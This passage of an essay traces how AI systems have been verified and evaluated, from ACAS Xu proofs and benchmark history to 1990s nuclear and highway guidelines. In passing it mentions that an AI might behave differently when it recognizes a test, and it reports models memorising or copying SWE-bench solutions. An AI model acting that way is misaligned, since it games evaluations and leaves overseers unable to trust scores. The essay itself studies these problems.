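| For a distant and much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (a low score is good) | 45 | Holds for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 |
| With an aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Holds for all |
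| Six properties, each about one region of inputs | 1 for each | 4 hold, 1 fails, no answer in time for 1 |

One of the failures revealed an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, which meant that the written property was wrong rather than the networks. V&V specialists had always warned that a specification could be wrong, and proof did not remove that problem.

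The proofs also have limits. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues concede does not guarantee a sound result. Checking just the first property in the table took about 110 hours of computing. The properties concern the advice, so proving them does not establish that aircraft following it will avoid each other. Katz and colleagues hoped to show that by combining their method with another analysis.

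### What to prove about a picture of a bird

For tasks such as recognizing birds, researchers have mostly verified local robustness. A network N is locally robust at an input x₀ if

for every x with ||x − x₀|| ≤ δ: N(x) = N(x₀).

In words, no change to the input smaller than δ alters the answer. Katz and colleagues tested this on one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. At some of them, no change of up to 0.1 altered the network's advice, while at another a change of 0.05 did. They also defined a version of this property that covers all inputs at once, but could prove it only for small networks.

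Local robustness resembles the absence of anomalies in a rule base, because a tool can check for either without knowing anything about the subject. But neither property ensures that a system's answers are correct. A network that answers "bluebird" for every photograph is perfectly robust, and a bank with consistent rules can still refuse the people it should accept. Goodloe suggests that robustness has attracted so much research because it is one of the few properties that anyone knows how to state.

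Verification of neural networks has nevertheless become an established subject. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed that year on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The organizers use standard file formats for the networks and specifications, and run every team's tool on hardware of equal cost. The competition resembles the shared experiment that Preece had proposed for expert systems, but it takes place alongside a conference on computer-aided verification, and its methods come mainly from automated theorem proving and optimization. Formal verification therefore reached machine learning largely independently of the workshops on expert systems.

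### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

The statistical definition also leaves much undecided. If the bank trains a model on 2,996 different applicants, 1,045,580 others remain without a label, and 2^1,045,580 different programs would match the training data perfectly. A held-out test rules out most of these programs, but many with the same score remain. Suppose that nearly all the homeowners in the bank's records are over 40. One model may approve people because they own a home and another because they are over 40. Both score well on these records, but they disagree about young homeowners, so at least one would score worse if the bank opened a branch in a town with many of them.

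Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start or order the training. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their results varied more under other conditions. For example, image classifiers differed in how well they handled pixelated pictures, and models for detecting eye disease differed on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

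These variations came from a choice that no developer would consider a decision about eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues recommended additional tests for the specific behavior an application needs. To design such a test, somebody has to say what the model should do with images from a new camera, which means writing a small piece of specification. Developers had been able to postpone writing it because their models scored well on held-out data.

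### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want to go much further and prove that powerful AI systems will not cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that such a system have three parts besides the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

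This is the definition of correctness from conventional software, with the world included in the program's environment. It addresses one gap in the ACAS Xu proofs, since a model of how aircraft move would connect the advice to actual collisions. Engineers can write a reasonable model for a collision-avoidance system.

Critics doubt that formal verification can rule out the most serious dangers of AI. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argued that a proof applies to a mathematical description and not to the physical world, and that the most serious threats involve systems too complicated to describe accurately. For example, a verifier might prove that a machine that makes DNA will never produce any sequence on a list of known viruses, but proving that it will never produce anything harmful would require a model of how every possible sequence affects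 the human body.

The proposal allows for uncertainty in the world model and for guarantees weaker than a complete proof. A guarantee based on cautious assumptions could be better than many successful tests, particularly if an AI might behave differently when it recognizes a test. But an error in the assumptions affects every conclusion that depends on them. As of 2026, nobody has produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose language model. The working examples concern narrower systems, and the most useful ones depend on limits that people already knew how to write down.

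### How much of the break this explains

The methods of V&V did not all need a complete specification, so the argument from correctness affects them differently.

| Method | What it needs | Could it apply to a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that every output is right | A complete specification | Only for the few tasks that have one |
| Proof of a minimum requirement | A precise limit and a model that a tool can analyze | Yes, for some networks |
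| Checking each output against a limit | A precise limit | Yes |
| Search for anomalies | Readable rules | Not directly |
| Blind comparison with experts | Cases and willing experts | Yes |

The argument fully explains only why the first method was absent. That was a small loss, because hardly anyone had proved an expert system correct either. Anomaly checkers could not run directly on a neural network because a network has no written rules to compare, and a complete specification of the task would not have changed that.

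Limited computing power and algorithms also made it hard to prove that a network met minimum requirements. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier method that could handle networks with at most 20 hidden units. They also tested five existing solvers on eight simple properties of two ACAS Xu networks, allowing four hours for each attempt. The most successful solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight. If good general-purpose tools still struggled in 2017, a V&V specialist in 1995 had little chance of proving anything about a useful network, even with a perfect specification.

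Neither obstacle applied to checking a program's outputs against limits or to comparing its answers blindly with those of experts. Rushby had described both methods by 1988, and neither requires access to the program's internals. If machine-learning developers neglected them, the lack of a specification for learned models cannot be the reason. Different ideas of correctness therefore explain only part of the break. They may also have had an indirect effect, since developers who believe a task cannot be specified are unlikely to look for parts of it that can be.

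## History of benchmarks: how test-set scores became the usual evidence

Machine-learning researchers had little reason to look for parts of a task that they could specify, because journals, rivals and funders already accepted a benchmark score as evidence. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a data set and a metric that a community of researchers adopts for comparing methods. Computer buyers used the idea first, and by 1976 US government agencies commonly ran standard programs on rival machines before choosing one.

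### A contest between rules and statistics

DARPA had supported AI since the 1960s with large grants and few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes program managers in the 1980s who lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had compared its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and it received little funding for most of the next 17 years.

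In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Each team would write a program to transcribe speech, and DARPA would test the programs on recordings that were new to all of them. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, but every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne organized the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon's program used hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings which sequences of sounds and words are probable. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won easily.

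Raji and colleagues also credit Fred Jelinek of IBM with developing this arrangement, which became known as the Common Task Framework. It needs public training data with labels, a set of competitors and a referee who scores their programs. It made comparison quick, since researchers could test a new idea within the hour. It also made exaggeration harder, because a team in Wayne's contest could not choose its own examples. AI researchers had often demonstrated programs on "toy problems", such as stacking imaginary blocks, and implied that the same methods would work on real ones. A manager who could not follow the mathematics could still see whether the error rate had fallen since the previous year.

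### Langley's editorial and the data from Irvine

In *Machine learning as an experimental science* (1988), Pat Langley of the University of California at Irvine recommended that researchers test learning programs on held-out sets of randomly chosen cases. He also recommended comparing the results with those of a crude strategy, such as always naming the most common class, as a program that never predicts bankruptcy does.

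Langley thought experiments were worthwhile only if they showed why a method succeeded or failed. He wanted researchers to go beyond ranking methods by adding noise to the data, removing parts of an algorithm and looking for conditions under which the weaker method performs better. But he put performance ahead of readability, and considered it "not relevant" whether people could understand what a program had learned unless its performance had also improved. Maintainers of expert systems, by contrast, had depended on readable rules.

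Langley expected comparisons to become more common once there were "standard databases". At his university, a graduate student named David Aha was creating such a collection, the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which Raji and colleagues date to 1987. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that anyone could download the data sets over the internet and that the fixed division into training and test data made it possible to rank algorithms.

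Drummond argued in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that researchers went on to ignore most of Langley's advice. The usual experiment became a "bake-off", in which researchers ran two algorithms on some of the Irvine data sets, applied a statistical test and declared a winner. They tuned their own algorithm carefully and typically left the other on its default settings.

The data could also mislead. Two sets of credit applications contained very different proportions of approvals, and nobody knew whether the lenders differed or the records were just collected differently. In a data set about DNA, half the sequences were positive, whereas the ratio of positives to negatives in real DNA is closer to 1 to 20. A program that recognizes 90% of the positives and wrongly reports 10% of the negatives is 90% accurate on either kind of data. On the Irvine data, 90% of the sequences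 it reports are genuine. In real DNA, it reports 0.9 genuine sequences and 2 false ones for every 21 it examines, so only 31% of its reports are right.

Drummond listed other things that a single score omits: the cost of different errors, the needs of end users, and the larger system around the program. V&V specialists would have counted most of these as part of validation. Drummond also thought that interest in understandable programs had declined partly because journals favored measurable results and nobody could measure understandability.

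### ImageNet and claims of general ability

ImageNet used the same approach on a much larger scale, with about 1.3 million labeled photographs and an annual contest from 2010 to 2017. The neural network that Hinton's student entered in 2012 closely resembled LeCun's 1989 network for reading zip codes, but it had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000, and its designers trained it on graphics cards. Its victory persuaded researchers that larger networks and more data would keep raising scores.

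Raji and colleagues use case studies of ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, to object to the claims that people based on such scores. ImageNet's creators described their project as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", but 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators presented it as a test of general language understanding, but they had asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and discarded some because of licensing problems or awkward file formats. In 2021 Microsoft called a high score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, "an important milestone toward general AI".

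The objection does not apply equally to every benchmark. Anyone could compare DARPA's recordings with the speech a transcription program would have to handle, but no such comparison is possible for "language understanding" because there is no agreed account of what it includes. Raji and colleagues accept that a good GLUE score shows an ability to carry knowledge across the included tasks. They want developers to write benchmarks for specific uses and to study broader abilities in other ways, such as analyzing errors or constructing cases to expose a particular weakness.

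### Two attempts to measure benchmark culture

Koch and Peterson studied how benchmarks had affected the field's choice of methods by interviewing 45 people, searching archives and analyzing 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading conferences. They used keywords to estimate how many papers appeared over time on each of five approaches. The number of papers on deep learning rose steeply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stagnated. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture" and partly blame benchmarks, because the least risky option for a researcher who needs a record score is to slightly improve the method that holds the current record.

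*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of such criticism, says the older methods "rapidly faded away". The counts don't support so strong a claim, because a steady number of papers in a growing field means that the methods lost share but were not abandoned. The dates also limit how much benchmarks can explain. Researchers competed on shared data for about 25 years while decision trees, Bayesian networks and support-vector machines each had a period of popularity. The field narrowed only when graphics cards and huge data sets favored one approach, as Koch and Peterson acknowledge. Their data begin in 1993, so their account of how benchmarks took over relies on documents and interviews, including some with the officials who introduced benchmarks.

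*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined how 200 papers evaluated their models. The papers came from conferences on language (ACL), computer vision (CVPR) and medical imaging (MICCAI). Five contained no model evaluation.

| | ACL | CVPR | MICCAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that evaluated a model | 97 | 73 | 25 |
| Used test data from the same source as the training data | 78 | 72 | 25 |
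| Used test data from a different source | 28 | 21 | 4 |
| Reported statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 |
| Reported error bars or similar | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Only 26 of the 195 papers gave any indication of how much a score might vary. None analyzed fairness, and few showed examples of a model's behavior or analyzed its errors. The sample is small, the team did the classification itself, and all the medical papers come from one year. But a few misclassified papers would not change the main pattern.

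Testing on data from the same source as the training data is a reasonable way to find out whether one algorithm learns better than another, and Hutchinson and colleagues do not conclude that the researchers who did so were careless. But a hospital needs to know what will happen when its doctors use the model. A test score can be used to predict that only if several assumptions hold, such as that all errors matter equally and that the hospital's patients resemble those in the test data.

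### A score and a validation plan

Suppose a company trains a classifier to decide from a photograph whether a mole might be a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It tests two versions on 10,000 new photographs, of which 500 show melanomas. Version A misses 100 melanomas and raises 300 false alarms, so it makes 400 errors and scores 96%. Version B misses 20 and raises 480 false alarms, so it makes 500 errors and scores 95%. A benchmark would rank A first. But if each false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, and a missed melanoma does as much harm as 50 such appointments, then A's errors do as much harm as 5,300 unnecessary appointments and B's as much as 1,480.

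The V&V literature of the 1990s would have suggested several questions before anyone chose between them.

| Question | What the score covers | What a validation plan would require |
|---|---|---|
| Who will use it? | Nothing | A trial to see whether family doctors make better decisions with it |
| Which inputs must it handle? | Photographs like those in the training data | A list of permitted cameras, ages and skin tones, with tests near the limits |
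| What does each error cost? | The total number of errors | Separate limits for missed melanomas and false alarms |
| What happens outside its scope? | Usually nothing | Tests with rashes, tattoos and blurred pictures, which it should decline to judge |
| What happens after a change? | A new total | A rerun of trusted cases, with a review of every answer that got worse |

The last question matters even when the score improves. If retraining reduces version B's errors from 500 to 400, it may have corrected 100 and introduced none, or corrected 350 and introduced 250. In the second case, a doctor who had learned when to distrust the old version would have to learn this again for the new one.

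This comparison is unfair to benchmarks in one respect, because it sets what machine-learning researchers usually did against what V&V specialists recommended. Few expert-system developers followed those recommendations either. Results on ten thousand photographs that a model's developers had kept out of training would be better evidence than most expert systems had.

### The case for benchmarks

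According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, statisticians recommended locking test data in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet. A researcher who sees the score after every attempt can gradually fit a program to the test, even without training on it. The same source says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked" for this reason, but that they did.

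One possible reason is that a contest only has to rank the methods correctly. If every team's score is five points too high, the best method still wins. Historical evidence suggests the rankings were often right. The statistical approach that won DARPA's contests overtook hand-written rules in speech recognition, and the methods that won on ImageNet proved useful far beyond it. Even Koch and Peterson, who regret the narrowing, conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because it accepted this kind of evaluation.

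Faster computers and more data would have brought some of that progress anyway, and nobody can rerun the period without benchmarks to see how much they contributed. The defense also concerns research. The success of neural networks in general is good evidence that work on ImageNet was a productive direction for researchers, but it does not show that a mole classifier's 96% score will hold in a particular clinic.

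### When the tests themselves are wrong

A benchmark score is only as reliable as the reference answers used to compute it. In 2026, audits of two programming benchmarks found that many of their reference answers, or the tests used in their place, were faulty.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a description of a problem in a real program and asks it to change the code. Hidden tests check whether the change solves the problem, and regression tests check that everything else still works. Because some of the original tests rejected correct solutions, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and released the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

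That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve, and that they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

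A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. But some models had passed tests that should have been almost impossible to pass. All the models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of certain problems or their official solutions, presumably because both were in their training data. A higher score could therefore result from better programming or from better recall of the training data.

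The audit covered only problems that a model tended to fail, so it was well suited to finding tests that were too strict. Tests that accept bad solutions would mostly belong to problems that models passed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented as more realistic and harder to memorize. Within eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. This time the faults included tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution.

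A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and memory or copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

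OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in the result. But an independent programmer who checked all of SWE-bench Pro also found many faults, and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24% in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The programmer had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. Outsiders could audit the benchmark because its tasks were public, unlike the private judgment of an expert who had approved an expert system's answers.

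The auditors were asking verification and validation questions about the tests. A task description is a small specification, so if a test checks for something the description omits, it enforces a requirement that nobody stated. Whether a maintainer would accept a change that passes the tests is a validation question. Neither of OpenAI's reports mentions the expert-system literature, but anyone who tests software against written requirements could arrive at the same questions.

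The programs that run benchmarks have faults as well. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) classified 16,560 problem reports about such programs. It also found that developers had been slow to adopt features that estimate a score's uncertainty or warn, as a regression test does, when a change has made results worse.

### Did benchmarks displace V&V?

DARPA's first contest took place in 1987, and the AAAI workshops on V&V began in 1988, the year of Langley's editorial. Both movements then grew for several years, and V&V research did not shrink until later in the 1990s, so the dates do not fit the idea that contests simply displaced V&V. Both movements also responded to the same dissatisfaction with how AI was evaluated. John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, had called for more rigorous evaluation in 1984, and Cohen and Howe published detailed advice on it in 1988. But contest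 organizers compared methods, while V&V specialists examined individual systems for the people who would depend on them, so success at one did not make the other unnecessary.

Benchmarks may have done more harm later, when companies began to put learned models into products. By then a score was easy to produce and had commercial value. Raji and colleagues report that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing. A manager whose customers accepted a score had less reason to pay for a trial with users. This effect is plausible but poorly documented, because Hutchinson and colleagues studied research papers, and companies keep most of their pre-release tests private.

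V&V specialists might have benefited from a benchmark of their own, such as the collection of faulty rule bases that participants in the 1992 Houston workshop had planned. The designers of COVER or SACCO could then have reported each year what percentage of the faults their tools found, and funders could have followed that figure. The collection would have been harder to assemble than the Irvine repository, because companies would have had to publish their own faulty rules.

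## Guidelines: what regulated industries wrote down and whether their later AI rules used it

Benchmarks helped researchers compare methods, but a nuclear regulator has to judge one program for one kind of power station. In the mid-1990s, some public bodies paid for written guidelines on how to do this for expert systems. When expert systems went out of fashion, regulators still had the same power stations to supervise, while professors could change subjects. Written knowledge about checking expert systems should therefore have been most likely to survive in these public bodies.

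### Eight volumes for nuclear power

The most detailed of these documents is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (1995). The commission and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, paid the contractor SAIC to do the work. SAIC's team began with methods for ordinary software and, EPRI reports, identified 153 techniques, each covering between two and 52 types of defect. The team could apply these techniques to every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, which needed specially developed tools.

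This gave utilities a practical way to divide the work. They could check an inference engine or a screen display like any other program, and only the rules needed something like an anomaly checker. The evidence for such tools came from SAIC's own experiment with planted faults. According to EPRI, its 20 participants were split evenly between two expert systems, and half of those on each system worked without tools. Each of the four groups had about five members, which is a small basis for advice to a whole industry.

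To use the guidelines, a utility first decides how strict the checking should be, which stage of development the system has reached, and which component to test next. It sets the strictness by putting the system in one of three classes, with Class 1 the strictest, based on the system's complexity and how much harm a failure could do. The three decisions lead to one of 16 "guideline packages". EPRI describes a package as a list of methods in the order to apply them, with the qualifications the checkers need, the measurements they should take and the criteria for accepting or rejecting the system. Eleven of the most important methods have their own step-by-step procedures.

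The research literature described many separate techniques but offered little advice on which to use first. The packages included that advice, along with guidance for managers on whom to assign and when to stop.

### Choosing tests for an emergency adviser

Mirsky, Hayes and Miller wrote the sixth volume, on how to choose validation scenarios. A scenario is a realistic run of the whole system in a situation that engineers know to be difficult, such as a sudden loss of power. Teams run scenarios last, after the reviews, rule checks and ordinary tests.

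The three first asked what the nuclear industry already did. They contacted 11 organizations, reviewed 29 documents and collected 39 cases of software validation. They found no regulation or standard for choosing scenarios. Most teams had run about 10 to 70 scenarios, but the number ranged from 2 to about 3,860. Engineers still agreed on what scenarios were for, so the volume mostly organizes what they were already doing. It sorts scenarios into five basic types, listed here in order of preference for new software.

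| Type | What engineers compare the program with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Measurements from a working power station | Instruments fail, and records of unusual events are scarce |
| Test | Measurements from an experimental facility | The facility is usually smaller than a real plant |
| Basics | Textbook physics | Most real situations are too complicated |
| Code | Another program that the industry trusts | The other program may be wrong |
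| Licensing | Cases that regulators require or recommend | The cases are deliberately pessimistic, not realistic |

The order depends on how closely each type resembles a real plant. A sixth type, regression scenarios, consists of trusted cases from the other five and comes first when a team has made only minor changes to an approved program.

Mirsky and colleagues tried the procedure on "System A", an expert system that helps the operators of a boiling-water reactor choose the right emergency procedure. In outline, it went as follows:

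1. They decided which types of scenario applied. Textbook physics, for example, cannot determine which emergency procedure an operator should follow.
2. They settled on at least 12 to 20 scenarios, with an emphasis on plant data.
3. They searched official reports for real events and chose six. These included a loss of outside power at Vermont Yankee, unstable water flow at Dresden, and a reactor at Browns Ferry that only partly shut down.
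4. They needed at least six more. They found nothing suitable among the test, basics and code types, so they turned to the accidents that US licensing documents require plants to analyze.

The team running the scenarios would then compare the program's answers with the source. It would accept the program if the answers matched the source reasonably closely, accept it conditionally if the differences needed some explanation, and reject it if the differences were large and nobody could explain them. If the official documents supplied too few cases, an engineer would invent more by choosing a difficult situation, an event that starts it and the state in which it should end.

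Real events with good records were valuable partly because there were so few. In 1991 the commission received about 1,900 reports of unusual events from power stations and sent special teams to investigate 16 of them. Those investigations recorded what the operators did and the state of the equipment, details needed to test an emergency adviser.

If 12 scenarios were chosen at random, success on all of them would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22%, by the formula used for the bank's loan system. But engineers choose these scenarios because they are hard, so success may be more reassuring than the formula suggests, though nobody can calculate by how much. Mirsky and colleagues accepted that there was no quantifiable way to ensure that a set of scenarios was adequate, and left the final choice to an experienced nuclear engineer.

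The procedure has two other weaknesses. Mirsky and colleagues presumed that a program's scenarios had been good enough if the commission had accepted the program, so they could not tell from their survey whether the industry's usual practice was too lax. Nearly all the software they surveyed belonged to the middle class, and they admitted they were less confident in their advice for Class 1, the systems whose failure would be most dangerous.

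### The highway handbook

The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995) covers programs that are less dangerous, but it contains more mathematics. James Wentworth of the agency and two co-authors tested its methods with pen and paper on PAMEX, an expert system for maintaining road surfaces, which has 327 rules and 20 input variables. They found programming errors that neither PAMEX's developers nor its users knew about.

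The handbook is a guide to hand-written rules, but one of the several ways it offers developers to get test cases is a held-out test set, a sample of data put aside at the beginning of the project. The sample should resemble the cases the system will handle in use. For example, if a third of a state's roads freeze every winter, about a third of the test cases should come from such roads.

To decide how many cases to test, developers first run a small trial. Suppose that a system gives the right advice in 93% of trial cases, and its developers want to show with 95% confidence that it is right at least 90% of the time. The largest acceptable standard error, a measure of how much the result varies from sample to sample, is

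(0.93 − 0.90) / 1.96 = 0.0153,

and the number of cases they need is

0.93 × 0.07 / 0.0153² ≈ 278.

The handbook misprints the standard error as 0.153. Anyone who repeated the calculation with that figure would conclude that three cases were enough.

Even 278 cases may be too few. If the system's true success rate is 93%, about half of all samples of that size will have a rate below 93%, and the developers will then fail to show that the true rate exceeds 90%. Doubling the sample would raise their chance of showing this to about three in four.

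Wentworth and colleagues also combined testing with proof. They divided the possible inputs into "Hoffman regions". Within a region, each condition that determines the system's path has the same truth value for every input, so the system always follows the same path. They argued that one successful test in a region is enough if developers have proved that the system meets its specification throughout that region. The only remaining risk is then a fault in the computer or its system software.

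The proof is essential. Suppose again that the bank's limit for a high income is mistakenly set at $60,000 instead of $50,000. Applicants with incomes of $30,000 and $55,000 then fall in the same region if their other answers match. A test on the first applicant gives the right result, but the second applicant gets the wrong one. A developer who tried to prove that the rules met the specification throughout the region would find the mistake, if the specification had the right figure.

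Twenty independent conditions give more than a million regions, so the handbook explains at length how to divide a rule base into smaller parts and check each one separately.

Many researchers had excluded rules with numerical weights from their definitions of an anomaly. For these rules, the handbook suggests using a neural network to predict each rule's confidence factor from those of similar rules. To measure similarity, developers give each condition the value 1 if a rule requires it to be true, 0 if the rule requires it to be false, and 0.5 if the rule does not mention it. They then use these values as coordinates to calculate the distance between two rules. A rule for roads that are busy and cracked is at distance 1 from a rule for roads that are busy and not cracked, and at distance 0.5 from a rule for all busy roads.

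Suppose three similar rules for the same repair have confidence factors of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5. The network would predict a much higher value for the third, so the developers would ask an expert about it. The expert might have a good reason for the low figure, or somebody might have made a typing error. The prediction doesn't show which, but it helps the expert focus on the rules that most need checking. A method from machine learning thus helped to validate an expert system, so at least some people in 1995 were using ideas from both fields.

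### How the research reached these documents

Both documents refer to the specialists' work. The bibliography by Miller, Hayes and Mirsky (1995) includes papers from the verification and validation workshops of 1988, 1989 and 1990, among them one by Judith Bachant on testing XCON and one by Marc Ayel and Laurence Vignollet on generating test cases. The highway handbook lists COVER, KB-Reducer and ripple-down rules. It also lists VALID, an ESPRIT project, as a tool that used a "meta-language", a language for describing other languages. A checker built this way need not be tied to one vendor's rule format.

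So the findings passed from researchers to the staff and contractors of public bodies. It is much less certain that they reached the people who built the systems. Neither document was binding. The nuclear guidelines were a contractor's report, and Wentworth presented the handbook as work in progress, not an official document, and planned to test it in several states over the following year. The Kuosheng power station in Taiwan installed a verified and validated version of System A, but Mirsky and colleagues cite a 1990 account of it, so it was not an early use of guidelines published in 1995.

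### Would the guidelines have worked for neural networks?

EPRI claimed that the nuclear guidelines also applied to neural networks and genetic algorithms, because developers write much of any AI system in conventional programming languages. This is true of the code that reads a neural network's inputs and displays its results. But the guidelines had least to offer for the network's trained parameters, the part that most needed checking, because these take the place of a knowledge base but contain no rules for SAIC's special tools to examine.

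Scenarios would have transferred more easily to machine learning. Mirsky and colleagues wrote that scenarios apply to both AI and conventional programs, since they test what a system does regardless of its structure. The bibliography includes a 1992 article by Bartlett and Uhrig about a neural network that diagnosed the status of a nuclear plant. An engineer could have run such a network on the events at Vermont Yankee and Browns Ferry and judged its answers in the same way as System A's.

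To cover neural networks, the procedure in the nuclear guidelines would have needed one addition, the highway handbook's rule about setting cases aside for testing. Records of serious events are so rare that a developer would want to train the network on them, but a network trained on the Browns Ferry records might get that case right and still fail on a similar one. The rule would have been hard to follow, because with only six good events, a developer could hardly spare any for training.

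### What became of the guidelines

The Federal Highway Administration remained interested in checking software after expert systems faded. A page on its website recommends the 1995 handbook as "the most complete reference to date" on several topics. The recommendation is not independent, since a note discloses that Rodger Knaus, president of the company Instant Recall, co-wrote the handbook. The Federal Highway Administration (2004) later published another handbook on verification and validation, from the same research center in Virginia, which covers highway software in general and presents new techniques. It appears to continue the same program of work under a broader name, though a shared publisher does not prove that the second handbook used the methods of the first.

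In two other cases, it is unclear whether the later AI guidance drew on the earlier work. Det Norske Veritas, now DNV, took part in the Safe-KBS project and the 1999 Oslo symposium, and in 2023 it published a recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint advice on developing AI systems in 2024. The gap between the earlier work and the AI guidance was 24 years at DNV and 29 at the Commission, long enough for most of the original staff to have retired or moved on.

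The commission was also less able to retain knowledge of the guidelines than its long life suggests, because SAIC's employees had done the work. It owned the eight volumes but did not employ the people who knew why one method came before another, or which advice they had doubted. A procedure can stay in a regulator's archive for decades without anyone on the staff knowing it is there.

NASA is the most likely place to find a direct link to learned models. In the 2000s it sponsored work on verifying neural networks for an experimental flight-control system on an F-15. Laura Pullum, Brian Taylor and Marjorie Darrah published guidance based on that work in 2007, designed for use alongside IEEE 1012, a general standard for verifying and validating software. Miller and colleagues list the 1986 edition of the same standard in their bibliography. If the NASA guidance and the nuclear guidelines have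 similar stages and checklists, the reason may be that both followed IEEE 1012. A shared method for examining a knowledge base would be better evidence of a link, because IEEE 1012 was not written for expert systems.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, includes tables that rate software techniques by safety level. One entry, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", is marked "not recommended" for the three highest of the four levels. It appeared in the first edition in the late 1990s, and the committee kept it in the second edition in 2010. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults, though people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI in safety systems. The table gives no reason for the warning and does not distinguish between a small rule base that engineers can check completely and a neural network that they cannot.

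A warning like this survives more easily than a method. A committee can copy one line of a table into the next edition without knowing the argument behind it, whereas SAIC's procedure is useful only to someone with the time to read it, suitable records and an experienced engineer. The line also has more influence, because companies seek certification under IEC 61508, while no utility had to follow the nuclear guidelines.

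### What a missing citation can prove

A missing citation proves even less about regulators than about researchers, because regulators usually cite laws, standards and their own current documents. An idea from a research workshop may have reached them through a standard that does not name its source. Regulators drafting a recent AI rule may also have read the 1995 guidelines and reasonably decided that they did not apply.

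Missing citations would be stronger evidence that the old guidelines were forgotten if work on the new rules had also gone into a problem those guidelines had solved. Choosing test scenarios is a good example because it doesn't depend on how a program works. Suppose a regulator's staff announced that nobody had ever set out how to choose realistic tests for an AI system in a control room, then spent two years developing a list that began with plant data and ended with licensing cases. That would be strong evidence, and the wasted effort could be estimated from the staff's time. If they instead developed a way to test how a network responds to a failing sensor, it would be no surprise that they didn't cite SAIC.

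## Industrial use: rule checking in decision tables, product configuration and ontologies

Regulators had little reason to reopen their guidelines once hardly anyone was building expert systems for nuclear plants, but banks and car makers kept writing rules. Contradictions and gaps in those rules therefore remained a practical problem. Some software for editing decision tables now checks for both, and similar checks run on car makers' option rules and on ontologies. V&V specialists worked directly on checking decision tables, but car makers' methods came mostly from research on automated theorem proving.

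### Decision tables from PROLOGA to DMN

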